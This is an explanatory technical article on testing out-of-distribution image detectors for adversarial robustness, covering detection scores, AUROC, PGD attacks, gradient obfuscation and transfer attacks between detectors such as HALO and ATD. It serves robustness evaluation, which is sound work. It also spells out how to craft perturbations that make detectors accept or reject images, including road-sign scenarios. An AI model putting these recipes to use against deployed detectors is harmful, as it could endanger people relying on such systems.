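# Testing the adversarial robustness of out-of-distribution detectors with transferred attacks

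## Out-of-distribution detectors and the attacks on them

An image classifier gives every picture one label from a fixed list. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, will therefore put even a handwritten digit into one of those ten classes, sometimes with high confidence. Inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). To catch OOD inputs, an OOD detector gives each input $x$ a score $g(x)$ and flags it when the score passes a threshold $\tau$. The system may then decline to answer, hand the picture to a person or, in a self-driving car, slow down.

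Small deliberate changes to an image can fool an out-of-distribution detector, much as they can fool a classifier. Several groups have trained detectors to withstand such changes, and some report success. But a failed attack is only weak evidence that a detector is robust, because the attack may have been poor. One way to check is to craft altered images against a second detector and test the first detector on them.

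### How a detector scores an input

Most detectors reuse an existing classifier. For $K$ classes, the network outputs $K$ numbers called logits, $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, which the softmax function turns into probabilities $p_k = e^{f_k}/\sum_i e^{f_i}$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, observed that the largest of these probabilities tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID ones. The simplest score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is therefore $g(x) = -\max_k p_k$. The probability itself is a poor measure of confidence (their digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91%), but a detector only requires it to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID ones.

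Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, uses the whole distribution rather than only its peak. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score similar to entropy and found that its results closely tracked those of MSP.

Both scores discard the overall size of the logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that information with the energy score, $E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$, which is lower for ID inputs. In their example from a CIFAR-10 classifier, an ID image and a photograph of a house number had nearly equal softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

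A different family uses the network's internal features $z$, usually those just before the final layer. The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian to each class, with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, and takes the distance to the nearest class, $\min_k (z-\mu_k)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$. Another detector uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example. Finally, one can train a separate discriminator network solely to tell ID from OOD inputs.

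Papers differ on the sign of the score. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses scores that are high for ID inputs, so its "score-minimising" attack makes an ID image look OOD. With $g$ as defined above, the same attack raises the score.

### AUROC, and what a value below 50 means

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plainer reading, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, also give: the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Counting ties as half,

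$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(g(x_{\text{out}}) > g(x_{\text{in}})\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(g(x_{\text{out}}) = g(x_{\text{in}})\big),$$

usually written in per cent. No threshold appears in it, and guessing earns 50.

In an invented example, two ID images score 0.1 and 0.4, and three OOD images score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 83. If an attacker then alters the OOD images until they score 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3, only two pairs are still in the right order and the AUROC drops to 33, below the 50 expected from random guessing. Random noise would produce such a result only by luck, but an attack pushes scores in a chosen direction, so it can reverse the ranking.

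Suppose instead that a detector gives all five images a score of 0.9 and has its threshold at 0.5. It is useless because it flags everything. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 50, and no attack can lower that AUROC as long as the score stays constant. An attacked AUROC near 50 therefore doesn't mean that a detector is half robust.

Something close to this happened in the experiments in *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020). Under attack, a detector called ROWL accepted 99.98% of OOD images as ID and still had an AUROC of 49.49. A detector trained with outlier exposure (explained below) accepted 99.94% but had an AUROC of 0.34. One would expect ROWL's numbers from a detector that can only score yes or no, because nearly all the pairs end up tied.

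### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a horse with a picture of a house, so the attacks have a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel. The change $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, and the altered image must stay within the valid range of pixel values. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, which is eight of a pixel's 256 brightness levels, or about 3% of the range. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argue that changes of this size leave the content of an image intact and criticise earlier work for testing at 1/255.

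The standard way to search within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the main test for classifiers. The attacker chooses a quantity $L$ to increase, computes its gradient with respect to the pixels, and repeats the update

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\delta^{(t)})\big)\Big).$$

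The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would increase $L$. The attack moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$ returns any pixel that has left the budget to its edge. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) starts from a random point in the budget and takes 40 steps of 0.5/255. These steps add up to 20/255, which is enough for a pixel to cross the budget's full width of 16/255.

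The natural choice of $L$ for attacking a detector is the OOD score or its negative. The choice has to fit the detector. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attack softmax-based scores by making the output flatter or more peaked, and warn that this attack may overestimate the robustness of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. Attacking the class label is also a poor substitute, since it can change an image's predicted class without making the detector any more likely to flag the image.

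The goal is to measure the robust AUROC, the AUROC under the worst perturbations within the budget. PGD finds bad perturbations but not necessarily the worst ones, so the AUROC measured under PGD is an upper bound on the robust AUROC. The bound can be very loose if the gradient doesn't guide PGD toward effective perturbations, a condition called gradient obfuscation.

### Three directions of attack

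Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, illustrate two of the directions with road signs. In an OOD→ID attack, someone alters a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it ($g(x+\delta) \le \tau$), and the classifier then labels it as, say, a stop sign. In an ID→OOD attack, someone alters a picture of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it ($g(x+\delta) > \tau$), and the car doesn't react to the sign properly.

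The ID→OOD case assumes that an altered stop sign is still in-distribution, which not everyone has accepted. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects to earlier studies that treated tampered images as abnormal and considered a detector right to flag them. Chen and colleagues define the allowed changes as ones that preserve the meaning of the image, and therefore whether it is in-distribution. Their convention seems better for a car approaching a stop sign, because rejecting the sign is a failure whether or not someone has altered the image.

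A "both" attack alters the ID and OOD images at once. Lyons Keenan and colleagues imagine an adversary who can make a clear road look hazardous to a car and a foggy one look normal, though they admit that the scenario is speculative. This is the harshest of the three stress tests because AUROC compares the scores of ID and OOD images in pairs, and the attack moves the two scores in opposite directions. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say this effectively doubles the attack budget.

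With the invented scores, raising the two ID scores to 0.5 and 0.7 without changing the OOD images leaves three of the six pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 50. If the OOD scores are also lowered to 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3, no pair is in the right order and the AUROC is 0. With perfect attacks, "both" can never give a higher AUROC than either single direction, because the attacker keeps every option from the single attack and gains more.

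### Full access and black-box attacks

PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the target's gradients, and so full access to its parameters. A detector's own attack is a white-box attack crafted on that detector and tested on it.

A black-box attacker has no such access. Some black-box attacks query the target repeatedly and keep the changes that help. Square Attack, for example, tries random changes, and the version that Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapted for detectors keeps a change only if it moves the output's entropy in the desired direction. Transferred attacks need no queries to the target. The attacker runs PGD or FGSM on a different detector, the source, and gives the resulting images to the target. An attack "from A to B" has A as the source and B as the target.

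Transferred attacks should be weaker than attacks computed directly on the target, because they exploit faults in the source model that the target may not share. On CIFAR-10, for example, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against PGD attacks computed on the network itself and 64% against transferred ones. If a transferred attack beats a direct one, that suggests something is wrong with the direct attack.

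### How the detectors are trained

Two ideas recur in the detectors that appear in transfer experiments. Outlier exposure (OE), from Hendrycks and colleagues, adds an extra set of OOD images to the training data and teaches the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes on them. Adversarial training, from Mądry and colleagues, attacks the training images during training, so that the network learns from the worst version of each image that the attack can find. Chen and colleagues combined the two in a method called ALOE, which minimises

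$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'+\delta),\,\mathcal U\big)\Big].$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ is the correct label, $\mathcal U$ is the uniform distribution over the classes and $\lambda$ is a weight. Removing both maximisations gives plain OE, which does not protect against attacks in either direction.

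Deleting only the first maximisation gives roughly ACET, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) introduced in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The original version attacked noise images, made by scrambling pixels or drawing them at random, whereas later descriptions use a set of natural outliers. ATOM also attacks only the outliers, but it assigns them to an extra class, $K+1$, whose probability serves as the OOD score. Before each pass through the data, it selects outliers that are hard for the current model to recognise. Neither method trains on attacked ID images, so neither defends against attacks in the ID→OOD direction.

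*Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2022) describes OSAD, which trains without outliers. It trains on attacked ID images, using layers that filter noise out of the features, a decoder trained to reconstruct the clean image, and a side task of recognising how the image has been transformed. Its detector is OpenMax, which converts distances from the class means into a probability that the image belongs to none of the known classes.

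ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator), by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, trains a discriminator on features from an adversarially trained classifier. The training data are features of attacked in-distribution images, features of attacked outliers, and fake features from a generator trained to fool the discriminator.

HALO, by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, uses a single classifier and penalises any difference between its outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image, for both ID images and outliers. A "helper" term limits the loss of accuracy on clean images that adversarial training usually causes. HALO's default score is GEN, a generalised form of entropy.

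### The datasets

CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. The two datasets share no classes, but some are similar, such as automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. When one dataset is the ID set, the other is often used as OOD data, which is a hard test for a detector.

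OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, pairs CIFAR-10 with six OOD sets. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are "near" OOD, meaning they contain different classes in a similar style of photograph. The "far" sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (scenes). Lyons Keenan and colleagues follow this pairing. Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead average over eight sets, including birds, flowers and household objects, and reserve SVHN for choosing the best discriminator during training. For extra training outliers, ATD uses Food-101, HALO uses a separate subset of ImageNet, and ATOM and ALOE use 80 Million Tiny Images. Average AUROCs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when both papers use CIFAR-10 and 8/255.

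## How useless gradients make a detector look robust

If the gradient that PGD follows is zero, wrong or random, the attack either doesn't move the input or moves it in unhelpful directions, and the AUROC stays high even if harmful perturbations exist within the budget. This problem is called gradient obfuscation or gradient masking. Researchers first found it in classifiers, where it discredited most of a batch of published defences.

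### Obfuscated gradients in classifiers

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks that stayed within each defence's stated budget defeated six of these completely and the other partially. The remaining two defences used adversarial training. One of these, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and the new attacks gave no reason to doubt its designers' claims.

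Athalye and colleagues call the effect obfuscation when a defence's design guarantees it. Masking is their broader term, which also covers networks that merely learn the effect. The difference matters little when measuring an AUROC, since PGD fails either way. They describe three ways gradients can be obfuscated.

A gradient is shattered if it doesn't exist or is incorrect, for instance because a step in the computation isn't differentiable. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, turns each pixel into a row of bits, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually flips no bits, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers attacked an adversarially trained network with a variant of PGD adapted to bits and measured 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the network's output,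 but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

Random, or "stochastic", gradients come from defences that use randomness. Stochastic activation pruning drops some of a network's units at random each time the network runs, so each run gives the gradient of a slightly different network. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took a single step along one such gradient. An attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget of 0.031.

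Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. The gradient of a chain of stages is a product with one factor per stage, so fifty factors of 0.5 shrink it to about $10^{-15}$ and fifty factors of 2 enlarge it to about $10^{15}$. PixelDefend uses a generative model to purify an image pixel by pixel before classifying it. Its designers thought it impractical to attack through the whole chain and reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9% by using an approximate gradient for the purification stage.

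One of the seven methods was a detector of adversarial images rather than OOD ones. Its failure was more embarrassing because it missed images that an attacker had crafted to fool the classifier with high confidence, without taking the detector into account.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of the problem. Each is a pair of results that come out in the wrong order, or a number that refuses to move:

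- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack is the stronger of the two, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. Images crafted on an ordinary adversarially trained network cut the accuracy of the thermometer defence to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds less than 100% of the time.
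- Random sampling, with 100,000 tries or more, finds harmful perturbations where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget brings no more success.

For a detector, the third sign is an AUROC that stays above 50 when the attack has no limit on the changes. Such an attack can replace every OOD image with the image the detector scores as most in-distribution. The detector then ranks no in-distribution image above an OOD image, though some may tie, so the AUROC cannot exceed 50. If PGD with an unlimited budget leaves it at 70, PGD isn't working. Athalye and colleagues warned that useless gradients may not always produce these signs.

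### Zero gradients on OOD inputs

OOD detectors are more prone to useless gradients than classifiers are because of the ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks. It outputs $\max(0, a)$, where $a$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. When $a$ is negative, the output stays at zero under small changes, so no gradient passes through the unit. If $a$ is negative for every unit in a layer, and no connection bypasses the layer, the gradient with respect to every pixel is exactly zero.

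*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) points out that a network that classifies ID images well is unlikely to be flat throughout the perturbation budget around them. Around OOD images, flatness is quite possible. Outlier exposure may even encourage it, because it trains the network to give the same uniform output on every outlier, and a constant output has zero gradient.

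To train their own detector, GOOD (for "guaranteed OOD detection"), Bitterwolf and colleagues compute an upper bound on the confidence that any perturbation within the budget could produce for each training outlier, and they train the network to lower this bound. They compute it with interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer instead of a single value. When they attacked GOOD models trained on MNIST, they found that most OOD images lay in regions where the gradient was exactly zero.

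If the score is flat all the way to the edge of the budget, no attack within the budget can change it, and the detector is robust there. For one GOOD model, the bounds guarantee an AUROC of 99.4 when the OOD images are greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 pictures, whatever an attacker does to them within the budget. But the score can also be flat around the original image and rise elsewhere within the budget. The gradient at the original image is zero in both cases, so whether an attack finds the higher score depends on where it starts and how often it restarts.

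The usual fix is to start PGD from a random point within the budget. On MNIST, where Bitterwolf and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3, this often made the problem worse, because a random change that large moved the image into a flat region. Starting within 0.01 of the original image worked better.

They also devised a non-random starting point. It raises the contrast as far as the budget allows by setting pixels brighter than 0.7 to 1 and darkening all others by 0.3, with a minimum of 0. These starting points more often had a gradient to follow. A single step could still land in another flat region, so the attack undid any step that failed to raise the confidence and halved the step size. Their standard attack ran for 500 steps with five restarts, and they combined it with other attacks, but they cautioned that they might still have overestimated the robustness of some detectors.

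### An example with one pixel

A single pixel is enough to show the problem. Let $x$ be the change in its brightness, so that the original OOD image has $x = 0$, and let the budget be $\varepsilon = 0.03$. The detector's confidence that the image is in-distribution is

$$c(x) = k \cdot \max(0,\; x - 0.02),$$

with some positive constant $k$. This is one ReLU unit. An OOD→ID attacker wants to raise $c$, and the best choice is $x = 0.03$, where $c = 0.01k$.

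PGD starting from the original image never reaches $x = 0.03$. The gradient at $x = 0$ is zero, so its sign is also zero and every update leaves the image unchanged. Suppose that every ID image has a confidence of $0.005k$ and that every OOD image behaves like this one. The AUROC under PGD is then 100, because the OOD images still have a confidence of 0. But the robust AUROC is 0, because at $x = 0.03$ each OOD image would have twice the confidence of any ID image.

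A random start helps here. The budget runs from −0.03 to 0.03, a width of 0.06, and the confidence has a slope only between 0.02 and 0.03. A uniformly random start lands on the slope one time in six, and from there PGD climbs to the edge. The chance that at least one of ten starts does so is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.84.$$

Suppose a second detector has confidence $0.5 + x$. Its gradient is positive everywhere, so PGD on this detector moves straight to $x = 0.03$. The first detector gives the same image a confidence of $0.01k$, so the attack succeeds without using the first detector's gradient. It works because the two detectors respond to brightness in the same direction. If the second detector's confidence fell with brightness, PGD would go to $x = -0.03$, and the first detector would still look robust.

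The 84% is badly misleading as a guide to real images. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Let the confidence now depend on the average change $\bar x$ over all of them, as $k \cdot \max(0, \bar x - 0.02)$. The harmful perturbation is as simple as before: brighten everything by 0.03. But in a random start some values go up and others go down, and the changes nearly cancel. The average has a standard deviation of

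$$\frac{0.06}{\sqrt{12}\cdot\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.0003,$$

which puts the beginning of the slope 64 standard deviations away. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance of landing on the slope is below $10^{-296}$. Ten restarts and ten billion are equally useless. An attack crafted on another detector that also responds to average brightness moves all 3,072 values together, and one step is enough.

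Real networks are easier to attack than this because they have many units with different thresholds, and the attack may need only a few of them to be active to get a usable gradient. Random restarts therefore help in practice, but a few failed restarts are poor evidence that no adversarial example exists.

The two toy detectors also show that useless gradients don't always produce all five signs. The one-pixel version shows four. Transferred attacks and random sampling both beat PGD from the original image, and PGD doesn't move with either a larger or an unlimited budget. The fifth sign is absent because FGSM and PGD fail equally. The version with 3,072 values shows only three signs, because random sampling fails as well.

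### Attacking the wrong output, or stopping too soon

An attack can also fail when the gradients are good, most plainly when it targets the wrong quantity. Shao and colleagues tested their detector OSAD on images altered to change the predicted class. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared this attack with one on the detection score, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. OSAD's AUROC fell only from 82.7 to 81.3 under the attack on the class, but to 54.4 under the attack on the detection score.

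The reverse comparison came out the same way. OSAD's classification accuracy was 41.9% under an attack on the class and 77.7% under an attack on the detection score. Evidently PGD found effective perturbations in both cases, but the original test had followed the wrong gradient, so better starting points or more restarts would not have fixed it. ATD's AUROC differed less between the two attacks, at 91.8 under the attack on the class and 83.7 under the attack on the detector.

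The other common fault is stopping the attack too early. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran PGD with 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps to find where the AUROC stopped falling. Ten steps were enough against OSAD and against HAT, a variant of adversarial training, but 50 were needed against ATD. Evaluating all three with ten steps would have favoured ATD, which is presumably why its designers attacked it with 100.

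Plotting AUROC against the number of steps is an easy way to check for this fault, but it does little to reveal obfuscation. In the one-pixel example, the curve is flat at 100, as it would be for a robust detector.

### Where detectors may obfuscate their gradients

Saturated scores can cause zero gradients, as inactive ReLU units do. Suppose a discriminator turns a single logit $s$ into a probability of being OOD, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The slope of $p$ with respect to $s$ is $p(1-p)$. At $s = 18$, $p$ is only about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ below 1, a difference that the usual 32-bit numbers cannot represent, so the computer rounds $p$ to 1 and the slope becomes exactly zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can follow a tiny slope but not a zero one. It therefore cannot move the OOD images to which the detector gives the highest OOD probabilities. Attacking $s$ instead of $p$ avoids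 the problem and works equally well for the attacker, because $p$ always rises with $s$.

Rounding also affects the AUROC directly because it can turn different scores into ties. Bitterwolf and colleagues found models whose confidences were indistinguishable for this reason. They define a stricter measure that counts ties as zero, so a constant score gets 0 instead of 50. The two measures agreed for all the models in their paper.

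Random smoothing is another source of random gradients. It replaces a model's output with its average output over many copies of the input, each with different noise added. This average may have a useful gradient, but an attacker has to estimate it from a limited number of noisy copies, and the estimate is mostly noise if there are too few. If the method counts votes for each class instead of averaging probabilities, the count changes in jumps, so the gradient is also shattered.

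A related case in the study by Athalye and colleagues shows how much this can exaggerate a defence's robustness. The defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns, which reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 32.8%. They called an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over freshly drawn patterns and reduced accuracy to 0%. Some smoothing methods come with a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on any attack failing, so this objection applies only to whatever robustness a smoothed detector appears to have beyond that guarantee.

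*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports obfuscated gradients in neural-ODE layers, though in classifiers rather than detectors. An ordinary residual network changes its features in separate jumps, $x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k)$. A neural ODE changes them continuously according to a differential equation, $dx/dt = f(x(t))$, and a numerical solver computes the result. The paper constrains the weights of these layers so that the equation is provably stable, meaning that a small enough change at the start leads to only a small change at the end. One of its networks, SOBlock, has a single such layer at the front of a small residual network. The paper trains SOBlock without adversarial examples and compares it on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 0.031, with the plain residual network trained with TRADES, a well-known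 form of adversarial training.

| Attack | Accuracy of SOBlock (%) | Accuracy with TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.57 | 76.29 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 62.35 | 45.24 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 55.43 | 44.70 |
| SPSA | 11.68 | 65.97 |
| CW | 0 | 39.77 |

The last two rows show that SOBlock is less robust than it looks in the first three, where it appears both more accurate and more robust than an adversarially trained network. SPSA estimates a direction by comparing outputs at random nearby points, without using the network's gradient. As expected, it is much weaker than PGD against the TRADES network, but it is much stronger than PGD against SOBlock. CW uses gradients of a different loss, and it reduced SOBlock's accuracy to zero.

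More steps would not have revealed SOBlock's weakness, since it lost only seven points between 20 and 1,000 steps. SONet, a sister network built entirely from stabilised layers, fell from 61.62% to 24.25% over the same range, so for that network part of the problem was that 20 steps were too few.

Huang and colleagues trace the effect to the solver. Many neural ODEs use an adaptive solver, which estimates its own error at each step and chooses the next step size accordingly. A small change to the image can therefore change the solver's steps, which disturbs the gradient. Under 20-step PGD, versions of SOBlock with adaptive solvers kept between 58% and 71% accuracy, while versions with the same stabilised design but fixed steps kept 0%. An ordinary neural ODE without the stabilisation kept 36% to 43% with an adaptive solver and 0% with fixed steps.

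This comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because each solver had its own trained network, and the fixed-step networks may have learned something more fragile. The results with SPSA and CW are better evidence because they concern the same network. They also don't contradict the proof of stability, which guarantees that each layer is safe within some radius, but not that the whole classifier is safe out to 0.031.

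A rival explanation is that neural ODEs are inherently robust. *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (2022) presents both explanations. The argument for inherent robustness is that the paths different inputs follow through the equation can never cross, so a perturbed input can't stray far once its neighbours' paths are fixed. This is a strong constraint in one dimension, where a path between two others must stay between them, but with thousands of features, paths can go around one another. Each explanation could be right about different networks, but non-crossing paths can't explain why a network stays at 62% under PGD and falls to zero under CW.

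This question matters for OOD detection because *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) introduces AROS, a detector that is built around a stabilised neural-ODE layer and scores well under PGD. The finding about SOBlock doesn't necessarily apply to AROS, because AROS takes its features from an adversarially trained network, and Mirzaei and Mathis also tested it with transferred attacks and with AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks. A neural ODE also doesn't always stop PGD. When they used an ordinary neural-ODE classifier as a detector, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, CIFAR-100 as OOD data and MSP as the score, 1,000 steps of PGD on both sets lowered its AUROC from 84.2 to 10.6.

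## How a transfer test between two detectors is run and read

The idea of checking a defence with attacks crafted on another model comes from work on classifiers.

### From a way of attacking to a way of checking

Transfer began as a way to attack a model without seeing inside it. Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, sent images to a target classifier, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a substitute model to imitate it. They then altered images by running FGSM on the substitute. After 800 queries, 96% of the altered images fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, and 89% fooled one hosted by Google. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the method to other kinds of classifier.

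Papernot and colleagues also ran this test on defended models. They trained a network on MNIST digits attacked with a budget of 0.15, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and tested it at 0.3. FGSM succeeded 10% of the time when computed on the network itself and 39% of the time when computed on a substitute. For a second network, trained with a budget of 0.3, both rates were close to 1%. At a test budget of 0.4, the direct attack on this second network succeeded more often than the transferred one, as one would expect, with rates of 30% and 10%. They concluded that training against very small changes merely masks the gradients. However, their direct attack took only one step, so a stronger direct attack might also have revealed the first network's weakness.

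*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports the same reversal on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. An earlier team had adversarially trained the Inception v3 network with a single-step attack to save computation, and expected its robustness to extend to transferred attacks. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Error of ordinary Inception v3 (%) | Error of adversarially trained version (%) |
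|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Own, one step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| Transferred from Inception v4, one step | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Own, two steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Own, a random step and then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

The one-step attack does far more damage to the ordinary network when computed directly than when transferred, but the transferred version does more damage to the adversarially trained network. The last row shows that adding a small random step before the direct attack raises the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. The transferred attack showed that the direct attack had understated the network's vulnerability, but it produced only about a quarter of that increase in error.

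The training itself caused this. A network can lower its training loss by resisting attacks or by making its gradient misleading, which weakens the attacks it trains on. In this case the gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10) but pointed in directions that didn't help the attack, so a check for zero gradients would have missed the problem.

By 2019 the comparison had become standard advice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend building an attack on a model similar to the defended one, transferring it, and verifying that it succeeds less often than a direct attack. They call the long checklist that includes this test neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some useless defences to pass every item.

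### Running the test on detectors

A detector test has more parts, because there are two kinds of image to attack and the result is an AUROC rather than an error rate. Lyons Keenan and colleagues exchanged attacks between HALO and ATD in roughly these steps:

1. Choose a source and a target, with the same ID and OOD test images for both.
2. Run PGD on the source, using a loss that fits the source's score. Push ID images toward OOD and OOD images toward ID.
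3. Store the altered images.
4. Score every stored image with both detectors.
5. Compare the target's AUROC on these images with its AUROC under its own attack and on clean images.

Swapping the detectors' roles gives the test in the other direction. The "both" attack needs no extra images, since it pairs the altered ID images with the altered OOD images. Each detector therefore has seven AUROCs for each OOD dataset: one clean, three under its own attacks and three under transferred ones.

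The choice of source model matters a great deal. Carlini and colleagues suggest a model as similar to the target as possible and trained on the same data. If the target adds a defence to an ordinary model, the ordinary model is worth trying because attacks on it work reliably. They also recommend a strong adversarially trained source, and attacks that fool several sources at once. Attacking several sources doesn't always help. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked three source models together, the resulting images were no more effective than those made against each model alone.

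A source with masked gradients is a poor choice because attacks computed from those gradients are weak. In the ImageNet experiments, one-step attacks from the ordinary Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error of 39.2%. Attacks from the adversarially trained Inception v3 gave only 31.1%, even though Inception v4 had no defence. The fourth step therefore scores the images with the source as well as the target. If the source's AUROC has hardly fallen, the images are probably too weak to test the target, and their failure to fool it is little evidence that it is robust.

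More steps don't necessarily make a transferred attack better. Tramèr and colleagues found that iterative attacks were stronger against the source model but transferred less well, and that their most effective transferred attacks were single-step. Those results come from ImageNet classifiers, but storing an FGSM version of each image alongside the PGD version takes little extra effort.

Two detectors may rescale pixels differently, so the budget has to apply to the original pixel range. Lyons Keenan and colleagues convert images to values between 0 and 1, attack and clip them there, and then restore the detector's scaling. Saving the altered images in a compressed format such as JPEG could damage the perturbation or push it outside the budget. Each altered image should also be labelled with the original it came from, because the per-image comparison described below depends on that link.

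### Fitting the loss to the score

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use one of three losses, depending on how the source detector computes its score. In these losses, $f_k$ are the logits, $D$ is the output of ATD's discriminator (1 for ID and 0 for OOD), and $p_{K+1}$ is the probability of ATOM's extra class.

| Source | Loss to increase for OOD→ID | Loss to increase for ID→OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-based detectors, including HALO | $\log\sum_k e^{f_k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k$ | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k - \log\sum_k e^{f_k}$ |
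| ATD | $-\log(1-D)$ | $-\log D$ |
| ATOM | $-\log p_{K+1}$ | $\log p_{K+1}$ |

The ATD losses are binary cross-entropy against the true label. An OOD image has label 0, so its loss is $-\log(1-D)$. The attack increases this loss, which pushes $D$ toward 1 and makes the image look more in-distribution. For ATOM, the attack lowers the probability of the extra class on OOD images and raises it on ID images.

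The first row needs more care. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe its purpose as lowering or raising entropy, but the formula is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the softmax output. Both quantities measure how far the output is from uniform, and they usually agree on which of two outputs is flatter. They can disagree, as an invented example with three classes shows:

| Softmax output | Cross-entropy loss | Entropy | Largest probability |
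|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.74 | 0.495 |

The first output is better for an attacker who wants an OOD image accepted, because it looks more in-distribution by both entropy and MSP. The second has a higher loss because one very small probability contributes a lot to it. It's unclear how often this conflict arises when PGD is run on a real network. Rerunning the attack with the detector's actual score as the loss would show whether it matters for a particular detector.

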